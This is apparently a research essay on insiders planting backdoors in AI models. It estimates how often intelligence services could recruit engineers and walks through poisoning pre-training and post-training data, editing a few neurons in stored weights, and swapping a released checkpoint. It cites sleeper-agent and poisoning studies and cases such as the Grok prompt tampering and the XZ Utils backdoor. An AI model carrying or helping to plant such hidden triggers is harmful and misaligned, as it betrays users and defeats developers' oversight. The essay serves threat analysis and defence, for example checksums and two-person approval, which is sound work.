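If each approach has a 5% chance of success, a service that approaches 20 people will recruit at least one of them 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). If the company then stops half of all recruits before they do damage, the service still succeeds about 40% of the time, even though 95% of the staff are loyal. If any popular model would serve its purpose, the service could also divide its approaches among several companies, so the risks at the ten developers aren't independent. They might all be low for years and then rise together when one government decides that a backdoor is worth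 having.

The cost probably wouldn't be prohibitive. Banerjee and Aarne describe a standard operation by a capable foreign intelligence agency as involving about 100 people for a year and a budget of up to $10m. A $10m budget would allow $500,000 for each of 20 approaches.

The 64% figure assumes that the first 19 people keep quiet. If each person who refuses instead has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, and a single report ends the operation, the service's chance of finding a recruit falls to about 33%. If half of those who refuse would report it, the service's chance falls below 10%. A developer may therefore gain more protection from staff who feel safe reporting a bribe offer or a threat to expose an affair than from the market penalty. Wilder's account suggests why many would hesitate to report, since a service that exploits debts and affairs picks people who have something to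 hide.

### How often insiders sabotage or spy

Every number in these calculations is a guess, and the result depends most on *a*. If only one person in a million attempted a backdoor each year, the insider risk at the 100-person developer would be 0.005%. The 0.1% risk from deterred management would be 20 times larger, and commercial deterrence would have addressed most of the problem.

Nobody has measured *a* for AI developers. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from espionage. Herbig's 67 offenders began spying within a 26-year period, or about 2.6 a year. If four million Americans had access to secrets at any one time (an illustrative figure), about one in 1.5 million of them would have started spying each year and later become publicly known. At that rate, the 100-person developer would face an insider risk of about 0.003%.

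The true rate for AI developers is probably higher. Herbig worked from public sources, so the count omits spies who were never caught or publicly named. Most people with access to secrets also know little that a foreign service would work hard to obtain, whereas an engineer with write access to a model with millions of users would be an obvious target. For insiders to pose as large a risk as the deterred management, *a* would have to be 1 in 50,000, about 30 times the espionage rate, which seems plausible for a leading developer. The original assumption of 1 in 10,000 is about 150 times the espionage rate, and nobody has yet justified it adequately.

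Surveys of companies give much larger numbers, but these are a poor guide to how many employees would poison a model. In the Software Engineering Institute's article, 47% of organisations reported an insider incident in a year. The Ponemon Sullivan Report's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks*, which the insider-risk company DTEX sponsored, covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, or about 21 each. Those incidents include carelessness and outsiders using stolen passwords.

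The 49 sabotage cases can't show how often sabotage occurs, because Keeney and colleagues collected known cases instead of counting sabotage across a defined workforce. They also warn that the cases may not be representative. The findings on behaviour may transfer better. Four in five of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried someone, and in 31% of cases another person knew something about the plan. A developer could use such warnings to catch an aggrieved engineer, but they would help less against an infiltrated agent, who has good reason to avoid worrying colleagues.

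Herbig's figures also allow a loose check on the main example's assumption that a developer stops half of attempts. About a quarter of the 67 offenders were intercepted before they passed on any information. If a developer stopped only a quarter of attempts, the insider risk in the example would rise from 0.5% to 0.75%. The figures can't be used to check the estimate of a 5% success rate per approach, because people who turned a foreign service down don't appear in a database of offenders.

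### Theft and the threat of prison

Foreign services have mostly used their recruits to obtain information. In 78% of Herbig's recent cases, the offence was classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. It is reasonable to lower *a* for this, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the database collects espionage-related offences and would probably miss a recruit who only carried out sabotage. Banerjee, in a separate post, says there are few public examples of states sabotaging each other's technology programmes. He adds that the most successful operations may never become public, since victims don't like to publicise them and attackers have no reason to.

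An intelligence service with a recruit inside an AI developer would also have to decide whether a backdoor was worth the risk of losing that person. An engineer who quietly copies research for ten years might be more useful. A closed model's weights would also be worth stealing, but an open-weight developer publishes its weights, which leaves less to steal and makes sabotage somewhat more attractive.

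Banerjee questions how much a simple backdoor would achieve. If it activated in all American code, testers would quite possibly notice before release, and if it needed an obscure phrase, it would affect only the few programs containing that phrase. He still sees a use for a backdoor that needs a phrase, because a service that had already broken into a target's systems could insert the phrase there. No one would need to insert Halden Rail's name, because it would already appear throughout the company's code.

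The threat of prison is more likely to restrain an engineer than the company's loss of customers. Banerjee and Aarne think the severe legal consequences provide some deterrence. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge other insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company granted.

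In the sabotage study, 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. About four in ten of the defendants were jailed, for an average of 12 months. These figures probably overstate an insider's chance of prosecution, because the researchers found their cases through court records, news reports and Secret Service investigations. The study also found that 85% of saboteurs ignored the consequences, which understates how well the threat of prison deters insiders, because anyone stopped by that threat would not have been in the study.

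An AI engineer's risk of prosecution depends on whether the developer can work out who changed the data and is willing to tell the police, not on how many customers the developer would lose. An engineer at an obscure laboratory could face the same sentence as one at a company with $10bn of business at stake.

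## Whether one person can plant a backdoor that survives to release

The estimate that a developer with 100 trusted people faces an insider risk of 0.5% a year counted every attempt the company fails to stop as a success. But such an attempt may still fail because the model doesn't learn the backdoor or because later training erases it. If only one in ten of these attempts left a working backdoor in the released weights, the risk would be 0.05% a year.

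The chance of success depends mostly on when the person intervenes. A late change has less training to survive, but fewer people can make one.

| Route | Who could use it | What might erase the backdoor | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Engineers who collect, filter or mix the data; data suppliers; outsiders who post text online | The rest of pre-training and all of post-training | The poisoned documents, if the developer keeps its data |
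| Post-training data | Engineers who assemble the examples; contractors who write or rate answers | Later stages of post-training | A smaller set of poisoned examples, and perhaps a log of who added them |
| Stored weights | Anyone with write access to saved checkpoints | Any training after the edit | A difference from the previous checkpoint |
| Whole checkpoint | Anyone who can change which file the developer releases | Usually nothing | A released file that doesn't match the one the developer tested |

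Developers divide this work differently, and at a small laboratory one engineer may have all four kinds of access.

### Pre-training data

Researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is far more text than one person could slip in. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

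The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The backdoor failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly as much text as three or four novels. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

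A data engineer could easily add that much text. An outsider would have to get it past the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne call the outsider's approach "spray and pray", because outsiders can't control whether the filters remove their text or whether the developer selects it for training. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider has to post about 250,000 to get 250 through. An insider who adds documents after the filter needs only 250, and one who works before it may know what it removes and write documents that pass.

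Even an outsider has some chance of success. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that with the same filter, someone attacking a model with five trillion parameters would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.00029% of its training data. Souly and colleagues cite a calculation by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pre-training dataset.

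One outsider seems to have succeeded against a leading developer. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. They rely on an account that the researcher co-wrote, and they don't say how reliably the bypass worked. The bypass counts as a backdoor because he planted it deliberately and it stayed hidden until somebody used it. It helped users misuse the model rather than harming them, which may be why Viola Zhou could still write in August 2026 that nobody had documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model.

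The DeepSeek case makes insiders look less necessary, at least for simple backdoors. An insider mainly gains reliability. Pliny had to wait for DeepSeek to collect his text, while an engineer on the data team could choose the training run and check that the documents were in it.

### What later training erases

Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because a developer would put the model through post-training before releasing it. In their tests, further training often removed the backdoor. They took a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained it on questions in German with answers in English. With 100 or more such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters.

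Those examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, though not against the trigger. A developer that had never heard of the Halden Rail backdoor wouldn't know to do this, but it might do so by accident if post-training included many examples of programs that correctly check who is opening an account.

An earlier and more worrying result came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper (January 2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues trained a Claude model to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which inserted vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues, both backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Training on good sample answers did the most to remove them, especially from smaller models. Hubinger's team added the backdoors after pre-training, so the experiment didn't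 show that a few hundred documents in the pre-training data would have the same lasting effect. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned pre-training data and found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, but most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not.

Two papers from October 2026 study training closer to the way companies now train coding models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned the pre-training data of models that turn requests into computer commands, then put the models through three clean stages of post-training: sample answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. After all three stages, the backdoor in a model with four billion parameters succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger was ordinary text, but only 10.5% of the time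 when it was rare text. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones, and without a trigger they produced the planted command at most 0.06% of the time.

The 92.7% is the share of requests for which the planted command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of producing the command, that chance would be about 8%, or about 0.3% for the rare trigger. The backdoor survived, but it might not activate on any given attempt.

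*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines backdoors in software-engineering agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps. Ordinary training on sample answers greatly weakened the backdoors, but later reinforcement learning could preserve what remained and in some settings strengthened it. The researchers also found that an attacker can strengthen a backdoor in advance so that more of it survives. They leave open whether longer or different training would remove the backdoor completely.

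Post-training is therefore an unreliable defence, but it is still an obstacle, and an outsider cannot tell whether a backdoor has survived it until the model is released. An insider with access to the intermediate checkpoints could check earlier and, if the backdoor was gone, might get another chance to plant one at a later stage.

### Post-training data

An insider who poisons the post-training data skips pre-training altogether. Banerjee and Aarne think that attacks at this stage may succeed more often, partly because most of the data is private and developers may check it less rigorously than text from the public web. For the same reason, they usually require an insider. (One exception is feedback from users, which some developers train on and which outsiders could manipulate.)

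Planting a backdoor takes few poisoned examples. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried to poison an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, she first taught the model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when it was told not to. She then taught it to write code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine, which it did reliably after ten poisoned examples. All of this cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

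Paxton-Fear altered a finished model, so her ten examples weren't diluted by a company's own post-training data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this dilution matters less than one might expect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which one contractor could write in a few days, gave a success rate above 80%.

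The timing of the poisoned examples mattered more. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack's success rate was close to zero. Later training may therefore remove a backdoor planted by a contractor who contributes to the first of several post-training stages, while one planted by an engineer who assembles the last dataset is much less likely to be removed this way. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the poisoning of public text.

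The poisoned examples are also evidence. Anyone who searched for Halden Rail would find it odd that the programs mentioning it all lack the same check, and a log of changes might show who had added them. Banerjee and Aarne agree that simple backdoors are easier to catch in the training data because the trigger appears in plain text. They are more concerned about two recent techniques. Against one, called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In the other, called an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from other examples, so neither has to appear in the data.

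Deleting the dataset wouldn't necessarily destroy the evidence either. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor and can leak those examples in their output.

### Stored weights

Someone who can change a saved checkpoint doesn't need to alter the training data. Microsoft has warned about both routes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each let an attacker run code on a machine where a coding agent is working.

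Banerjee and Aarne are less concerned about direct changes to the weights than about poisoned data because they expect developers to notice such changes. They have in mind setting weights to zero and adding random noise. Blocks of zeros are easy to see. Noise makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text, which developers would notice because they routinely save checkpoints and record how well each one predicts.

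Microsoft's Lazarus research, published in November 2026, concerns a much smaller change. A model contains a very large number of neurons, small units of calculation governed by the weights, and many hardly ever activate. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, changing fewer than ten of these dormant neurons created a backdoor without any retraining. The altered model still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

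TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one of the tests. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and asked the model to repair a server program. The model worked as expected for three steps. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which triggered the backdoor, and the model issued a command to download and run an external script.

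Banerjee and Aarne ranked this route lower because zeros and noise damage the whole model, which would cause a sudden drop in its scores. That reason doesn't apply to Lazarus, because the model performs normally until it meets the trigger. Comparing the file with a trusted original can still reveal the edits, because they change a few weights by a large amount, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. For this to work, the developer needs an original that the person who edited the checkpoint can't also edit.

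Staff with write access to the stored weights could do this, and they may include engineers responsible for storage and release as well as researchers. They wouldn't necessarily need much expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft's statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "discovered most of this threat autonomously". If an AI system can do most of the research, an infrastructure engineer with no background in training models becomes a more plausible culprit.

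The backdoor Papailiopoulos built is also fairly crude. His method makes the model write out a fixed command, which is useful to someone trying to break into a machine running an agent. The Halden Rail backdoor would have to recognise the right kind of program, however it was written, and leave out one check while getting the rest right. Nothing reported about Lazarus shows that a handful of neurons could do this. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence".

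### A replaced checkpoint

An insider could also train a separate copy of the model with the backdoor and swap it for the real one. Forethought suggests that this could be much easier than a sophisticated data poisoning attack, because the poisoned examples never pass through the company's data filters and, if the swap happens at the end of training, no further training can weaken the backdoor. Forethought also suspects that frontier AI companies don't currently prevent such swaps reliably, though this is an impression, not a survey finding.

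An experiment by the security company AISLE, published in July 2026 as *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, gives some idea of what the copy might be able to do. A researcher fine-tuned a backdoor into each of five finished open-weight models with different designs. The models behaved normally in every test outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but inserted the planted code every time they were asked to change a kernel file. This is closer to Halden Rail than most of the experiments, because the trigger was the project the model was working on rather than a strange phrase.

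AISLE sells security products and tested its own backdoors, but the basic result isn't surprising. Planting a backdoor that survives to release is easiest when someone fine-tunes a finished model with full control of the data and nobody trains the model afterwards.

To get the copy released, which is the hard part, the insider must control the upload or be able to change the file after the company has tested it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that developers use checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the published file's checksum doesn't match that of the tested checkpoint, somebody has swapped or edited the weights. Checksums work well for a finished model, but a swap during training is harder to spot because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed file to compare them with.

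Open-weight release makes a swap riskier for the insider in one way, because the insider can't undo it. On a company's own servers, someone could replace the model for a week and then restore the original. Once the company has published the weights, thousands of people may have the altered file, and the company would find the mismatch if it ever compared that file with its own records.

### Whether these backdoors would be any use

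In the article that KrASIA republished, the Michigan professor Jason Corso objected that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably.

The experiments support Corso's objection most on pre-training data. Souly and colleagues removed their backdoors with fairly little extra training, and in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* the rare trigger almost stopped working. His objection is much weaker for changes made near the end. AISLE's models retained their condition perfectly in its tests, and Lazarus required no poisoned data.

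Reliability also matters less for some purposes than for others. Suppose the Halden Rail backdoor activates only 8% of the time. If the company asks the model for 50 programs that need the check the backdoor omits, the chance that at least one lacks it is about 98%. The same 8% rate would be much less useful to a spy who needs the backdoor to work on one particular night.

A sceptic can also object that the models in these experiments are small. The largest that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, while the leading models have hundreds of billions or even trillions. Their results cover a 22-fold range in size, and a model with one trillion parameters would be a further 77 times larger. Nobody outside the large developers can easily afford to test models of that size. But the available evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Paxton-Fear found this, and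 Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from a small amount of poisoned data. The results may not extend to the largest models, but there is no particular reason to think those models would be safe.

The simplicity of the planted behaviour is a better reason for doubt. Gibberish, a switch to German and a fixed command are easy to define and measure, which is partly why researchers choose them. A useful covert weapon like the Halden Rail backdoor has to work in different programming languages, leave code that passes the customer's tests, and stay inactive when a user mentions another train operator. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the trigger and found that Pythia sometimes reacted to them just after poisoning, but mostly stopped after further clean training. Still, distinguishing one phrase from another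 is simpler than choosing which security check to leave out so that a reviewer is least likely to notice.

A secret loyalty would be even harder to plant. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for somebody without a trigger, although they expect this may change soon. They are also unsure whether poisoned pre-training data could ever produce such a precise disposition. One person today could plausibly plant a backdoor that inserts a known flaw under a known condition, but the evidence doesn't show that one person could make a model serve a foreign government's interests in general.

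Finally, many people work on a large training run, and their decisions can remove a backdoor by accident. A colleague may drop the poisoned dataset because it lowers a test score, or restart training from an earlier checkpoint after an unrelated fault. If a pre-training backdoor has to survive five such decisions, each with an 80% chance of leaving it intact, it reaches the end only about a third of the time. Companies can also add deliberate obstacles. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different teams different parts of the data filter so that no one insider understands all of it, though they admit that this slows work and concentrates knowledge in a few people.

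But a large team may still have few reviewers. Nobody reads all of the trillions of tokens in the training data, and even a large and honest team could easily miss 250 bad documents among billions. More staff can also mean more people with write access. A backdoor inserted near the end of the process may have to survive only one or two more decisions.

This changes who matters most in the earlier estimate. Suppose 90 of the 100 people can change only training data, where an unstopped attempt works 20% of the time, and the other ten can change the final weights, where it works 90% of the time. These percentages are guesses. If each person still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt, and half of attempts are stopped, the yearly risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.14%, and the ten people account for a third of it. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the final weights would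 cut the total to about 0.1% if it stopped nine in ten attempts by that group. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from the training data, which is much harder to check.

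## Employees and contractors who tampered with their employers' products

The ten people in the last example who could change the final weights were hypothetical, and no public case appears to involve a real insider with that access. People have tampered with AI systems in cruder ways, and a few have planted hidden triggers in other kinds of software. These cases can't be used to estimate how often insiders try to backdoor models, but they show how insiders got access, how they avoided review and what eventually gave them away.

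### Tampering at AI developers

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. The company alleged that he tampered with an internal project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). According to the South China Morning Post, he worked on the team that develops ByteDance's advertising technology.

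ByteDance confirmed the dismissal only in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media. It said it had informed his university and industry associations, and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models. In the same statement, covered in Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*, ByteDance called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars seriously exaggerated. Insurance Journal (2024), however, describes the target as the company's large language model training infrastructure. ByteDance has an interest in playing down the damage, so its account isn't conclusive either.

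In November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1m), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal notes that suing an intern is unusual, especially for so much money. The dispute did not end his research career. Yicai reports that in December a paper on image generation he wrote with colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University won an award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

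The public accounts don't establish how the intern hid the changes or how the company traced them to him. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that information is limited but conclude that even junior insiders could seriously threaten AI models. ByteDance's allegations, if true, support this conclusion with regard to access, since an intern was able to interfere with a training project for weeks. But disrupting training is much easier than planting a backdoor, which has to leave the model working normally.

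The next two cases are about changes to what a released product told its users. Both happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. Anyone with permission to edit it can change the model's behaviour in minutes, without retraining the model or editing its weights.

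In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White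 Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks, and The Decoder (2025) reports that it has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

xAI's experience counts against the view that a company with a lot to lose will police its own staff. It had been publicly embarrassed by an unapproved prompt, and three months later its review process failed to stop another. The company may protect its weights better than its prompts, which staff need to edit often. But a colleague can read a prompt in a few minutes, so prompts are far easier to review than training data.

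The only evidence that these changes were unauthorised is xAI's own statement. A company has a reason to blame an embarrassing instruction on a rogue employee, and outsiders can't check. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects this to another directive, which appears to have been the company's own and which xAI then removed. Somebody reading Grok's posts could not easily have told the unauthorised instruction in May from the apparently authorised one in July.

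The intern allegedly disrupted training and the xAI employees altered instructions, but none of this was a backdoor in the weights. No later case of an employee tampering with a model at an AI laboratory appears to have become public. Most known insider cases in the industry concern theft. Three of the four that Reese and colleagues list are accusations that engineers at Tesla, Google and Yahoo took code or trade secrets.

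### The lottery that drew predictable numbers

The closest match to a triggered backdoor comes from American state lotteries. In 2003 Eddie Tipton joined the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for more than 30 states, and became its information-security director. He helped write the software that picked winning numbers and, according to Courthouse News, helped draft the security policies for the computers that ran it. Lottery staff in Wisconsin told investigators he had built the software for their three machines and sometimes had remote access to maintain them.

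In *The man who cracked the lottery*, Forgrave explains that each machine was supposed to take a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation in the surrounding air. The machine used the reading as the seed, or starting number, for an algorithm that produced the winning numbers. Nobody could predict the draw because the reading was unpredictable.

Tipton altered one of the program's files. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) sets out three conditions that all had to hold before his code took over:

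- The draw fell on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.
- It took place after 8 p.m.
- The day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

In a non-leap year, those three days are 27 May, 23 November and 29 December. When the conditions held, the machine calculated its seeds from facts Tipton knew, such as its own name and how many numbers the game drew. For Iowa's Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010, this cut the possible results from 10.9 million to a few hundred. Tipton would set a test computer to the date and time of the coming draw, run the program repeatedly, and write down the results for a friend or relative to play.

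Testers were very unlikely to set off the trigger by accident. Wisconsin's Megabucks game held 314 draws between 29 December 2007 and 29 December 2010, and Tipton's code altered four of them. A test on a randomly chosen draw evening would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of activating the code. Even then, the tester would have seen six ordinary-looking numbers and needed many repeated draws to notice that they came from a small set.

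Tipton bypassed the machines' outside certification. The association normally submitted the code for new machines to an outside firm before a lottery used them, but the altered file in Wisconsin was not the one it had submitted. Fox News, citing court documents, reports that somebody installed the extra code after the firm had verified the machine.

Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who had collected one of the prizes, told investigators how Tipton claimed to have done this. Tipton compiled the code on camera while an external auditor watched online, then substituted his own file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. This account is secondhand, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, they show a weakness in using checksums to protect released weights. Some older kinds of checksum are easy to match with a different file, although modern cryptographic ones make this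 practically impossible.

The first rigged draw took place in Colorado in November 2005, and Tipton's brother won. Rhodes said that the FBI interviewed the brother about it, but the scheme continued for years. It began to fail when Tipton himself bought the ticket that won the $16.5m Hot Lotto jackpot of December 2010. Nobody claimed the prize for almost a year. Lawyers then tried to claim it for a trust without naming the buyer, which Iowa's rules didn't allow, and the state opened an investigation.

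In October 2014 investigators released a video of the buyer at a petrol station. People who had worked with Tipton at several lotteries recognised his voice. A jury convicted him in July 2015, although prosecutors wrongly argued that he had used a thumb drive to put self-deleting software on a draw computer. Nobody could check this theory because both Iowa computers had since been wiped.

Wisconsin had kept its old machines in storage. In January 2016 analysts reported the altered file, and when they recreated the conditions of the four affected draws, the machines produced the winning numbers. The code had gone unnoticed for ten years, although Forgrave writes that it wasn't hidden and that anyone who knew what to look for could have found it.

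Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 to ongoing criminal conduct and was sentenced to up to 25 years, according to The Gazette. A court overturned his earlier conviction that year on time limits because Iowa had not shown that it investigated with due diligence, according to Justia's summary of *State v. Tipton*. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that prosecutors had already agreed to drop that conviction as part of the plea. Iowa released him on parole in 2022, after about five years. By then he had filed a lawsuit claiming that he had pleaded guilty under duress.

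The fraud cost the association far more than Tipton says he gained. Associated Press' *Iowa man convicted in lottery-rigging scheme is paroled* reports his claim that he kept only $351,000 of the more than $2.2m that the winning tickets brought in. A court ordered him to repay $2.2m, part of it jointly with his brother. By 2019 he had paid less than $2,000, according to Associated Press' *Eddie Tipton, Iowa Man Convicted Of Lottery Rigging Scheme In Colorado*. The association agreed to pay $4.3m to refund players, about 12 times what he said he kept. It also settled with a later Hot Lotto winner who argued that the rigged $16.5m jackpot should have rolled over into his prize, as Associated Press (2019) reports. The case fits Kornhauser and Sykes' point that employees usually can't pay for the harm they cause.

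A lottery depends on people believing that its draws are random, so the association had strong reason to prevent what Tipton did. It had hired a security director, written security policies and arranged outside checks, but Tipton was the security director, had helped write the policies and knew how the checks worked. The association is a non-profit that belongs to the state lotteries, so it didn't face quite the same commercial pressure as an AI company, but its members could have taken their business elsewhere.

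### A volunteer who became a maintainer

An outsider can also earn write access without being hired. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the project. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan had permission to publish new versions.

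In February 2024 Jia Tan, a maintainer of the compression software XZ Utils, released a version with a backdoor. It affected the program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, and it would have let anyone with a particular cryptographic key, which served as the trigger, run commands on the machine. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a step needed to activate it appeared only in the packages that Linux distributors downloaded, not in the public source code. An AI insider who swapped a tested checkpoint for an altered one would exploit the same gap between what people check and what they receive.

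Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Distributors withdrew the affected versions, which had mostly reached only test editions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and the account's owner has faced no known punishment.

The XZ Utils case shows how patient a saboteur can be. Jia Tan did more than two years of genuine work before planting a backdoor, while most of the saboteurs that Keeney and colleagues studied used crude methods, often in revenge. A background check on an AI developer's new engineer might find only similar good work. The case can't show whether commercial stakes restrain anyone, because XZ Utils had no shareholders or paying customers.

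### Remote workers under false identities

North Korean workers have taken remote technology jobs at hundreds of Western companies under stolen or invented identities. An accomplice in the United States often receives the employer's laptop and keeps it online at home, so the worker seems to be in the country. Christina Chapman, who ran one of these "laptop farms" in Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

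Most of these workers seem to have come for the wages, but some have tampered with their employers' software. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a man who had worked as a developer for a blockchain company in Atlanta. Prosecutors allege that in March 2022 he changed the code of two of the company's smart contracts, which are programs that move cryptocurrency automatically, and stole about $740,000. He and three other defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges.

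KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to spot fraud, caught its impostor much sooner. A new software engineer had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen identity and an altered photograph. His company laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and the company cut off the laptop that evening, before he had reached any of its systems or data. KnowBe4 disclosed the episode publicly in July 2024, although it was embarrassing for a security firm. This counts only slightly against the argument that companies always hide their insiders, because KnowBe4 had stopped this one before he did any harm.

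These cases weaken the assumption that vetting will keep hostile people out of an AI developer. The impostors got through ordinary recruitment at companies with good reason to care who they hired. A new recruit at a large AI laboratory would not usually be allowed to edit the final weights, but might well get access to some of the training data or the code that processes it.

### Companies that supply and store training data

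AI developers also pay outside companies for post-training data. These vendors recruit contractors to write sample answers, rank a model's outputs or check each other's work. A contractor usually works through a website and never sees the model's weights or the developer's code, but submitting examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. If 100 contractors each produced 500 of a vendor's 50,000 examples, the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be between a tenth and a fifth of one contractor's work.

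Reviewers would catch some of these examples, particularly if several contractors rated the same answer. A sample program for Halden Rail that lacked one check might still pass, because reviewers often look at whether code does what the customer asked. A vendor's own engineers are better placed to tamper than its contractors, because they can assemble the final dataset after the reviews, and the developer may have no earlier copy to compare it with.

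There appears to be no public case of a labelling vendor or its staff poisoning a developer's data, but researchers have found weaknesses at other companies in the supply chain. Reese and colleagues describe how the security company Wiz got into private AI models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and into customers' private AI files on a service run by the software company SAP. Wiz was testing the defences and reported what it found. On Hugging Face, the same weaknesses would have let a malicious intruder start modifying models.

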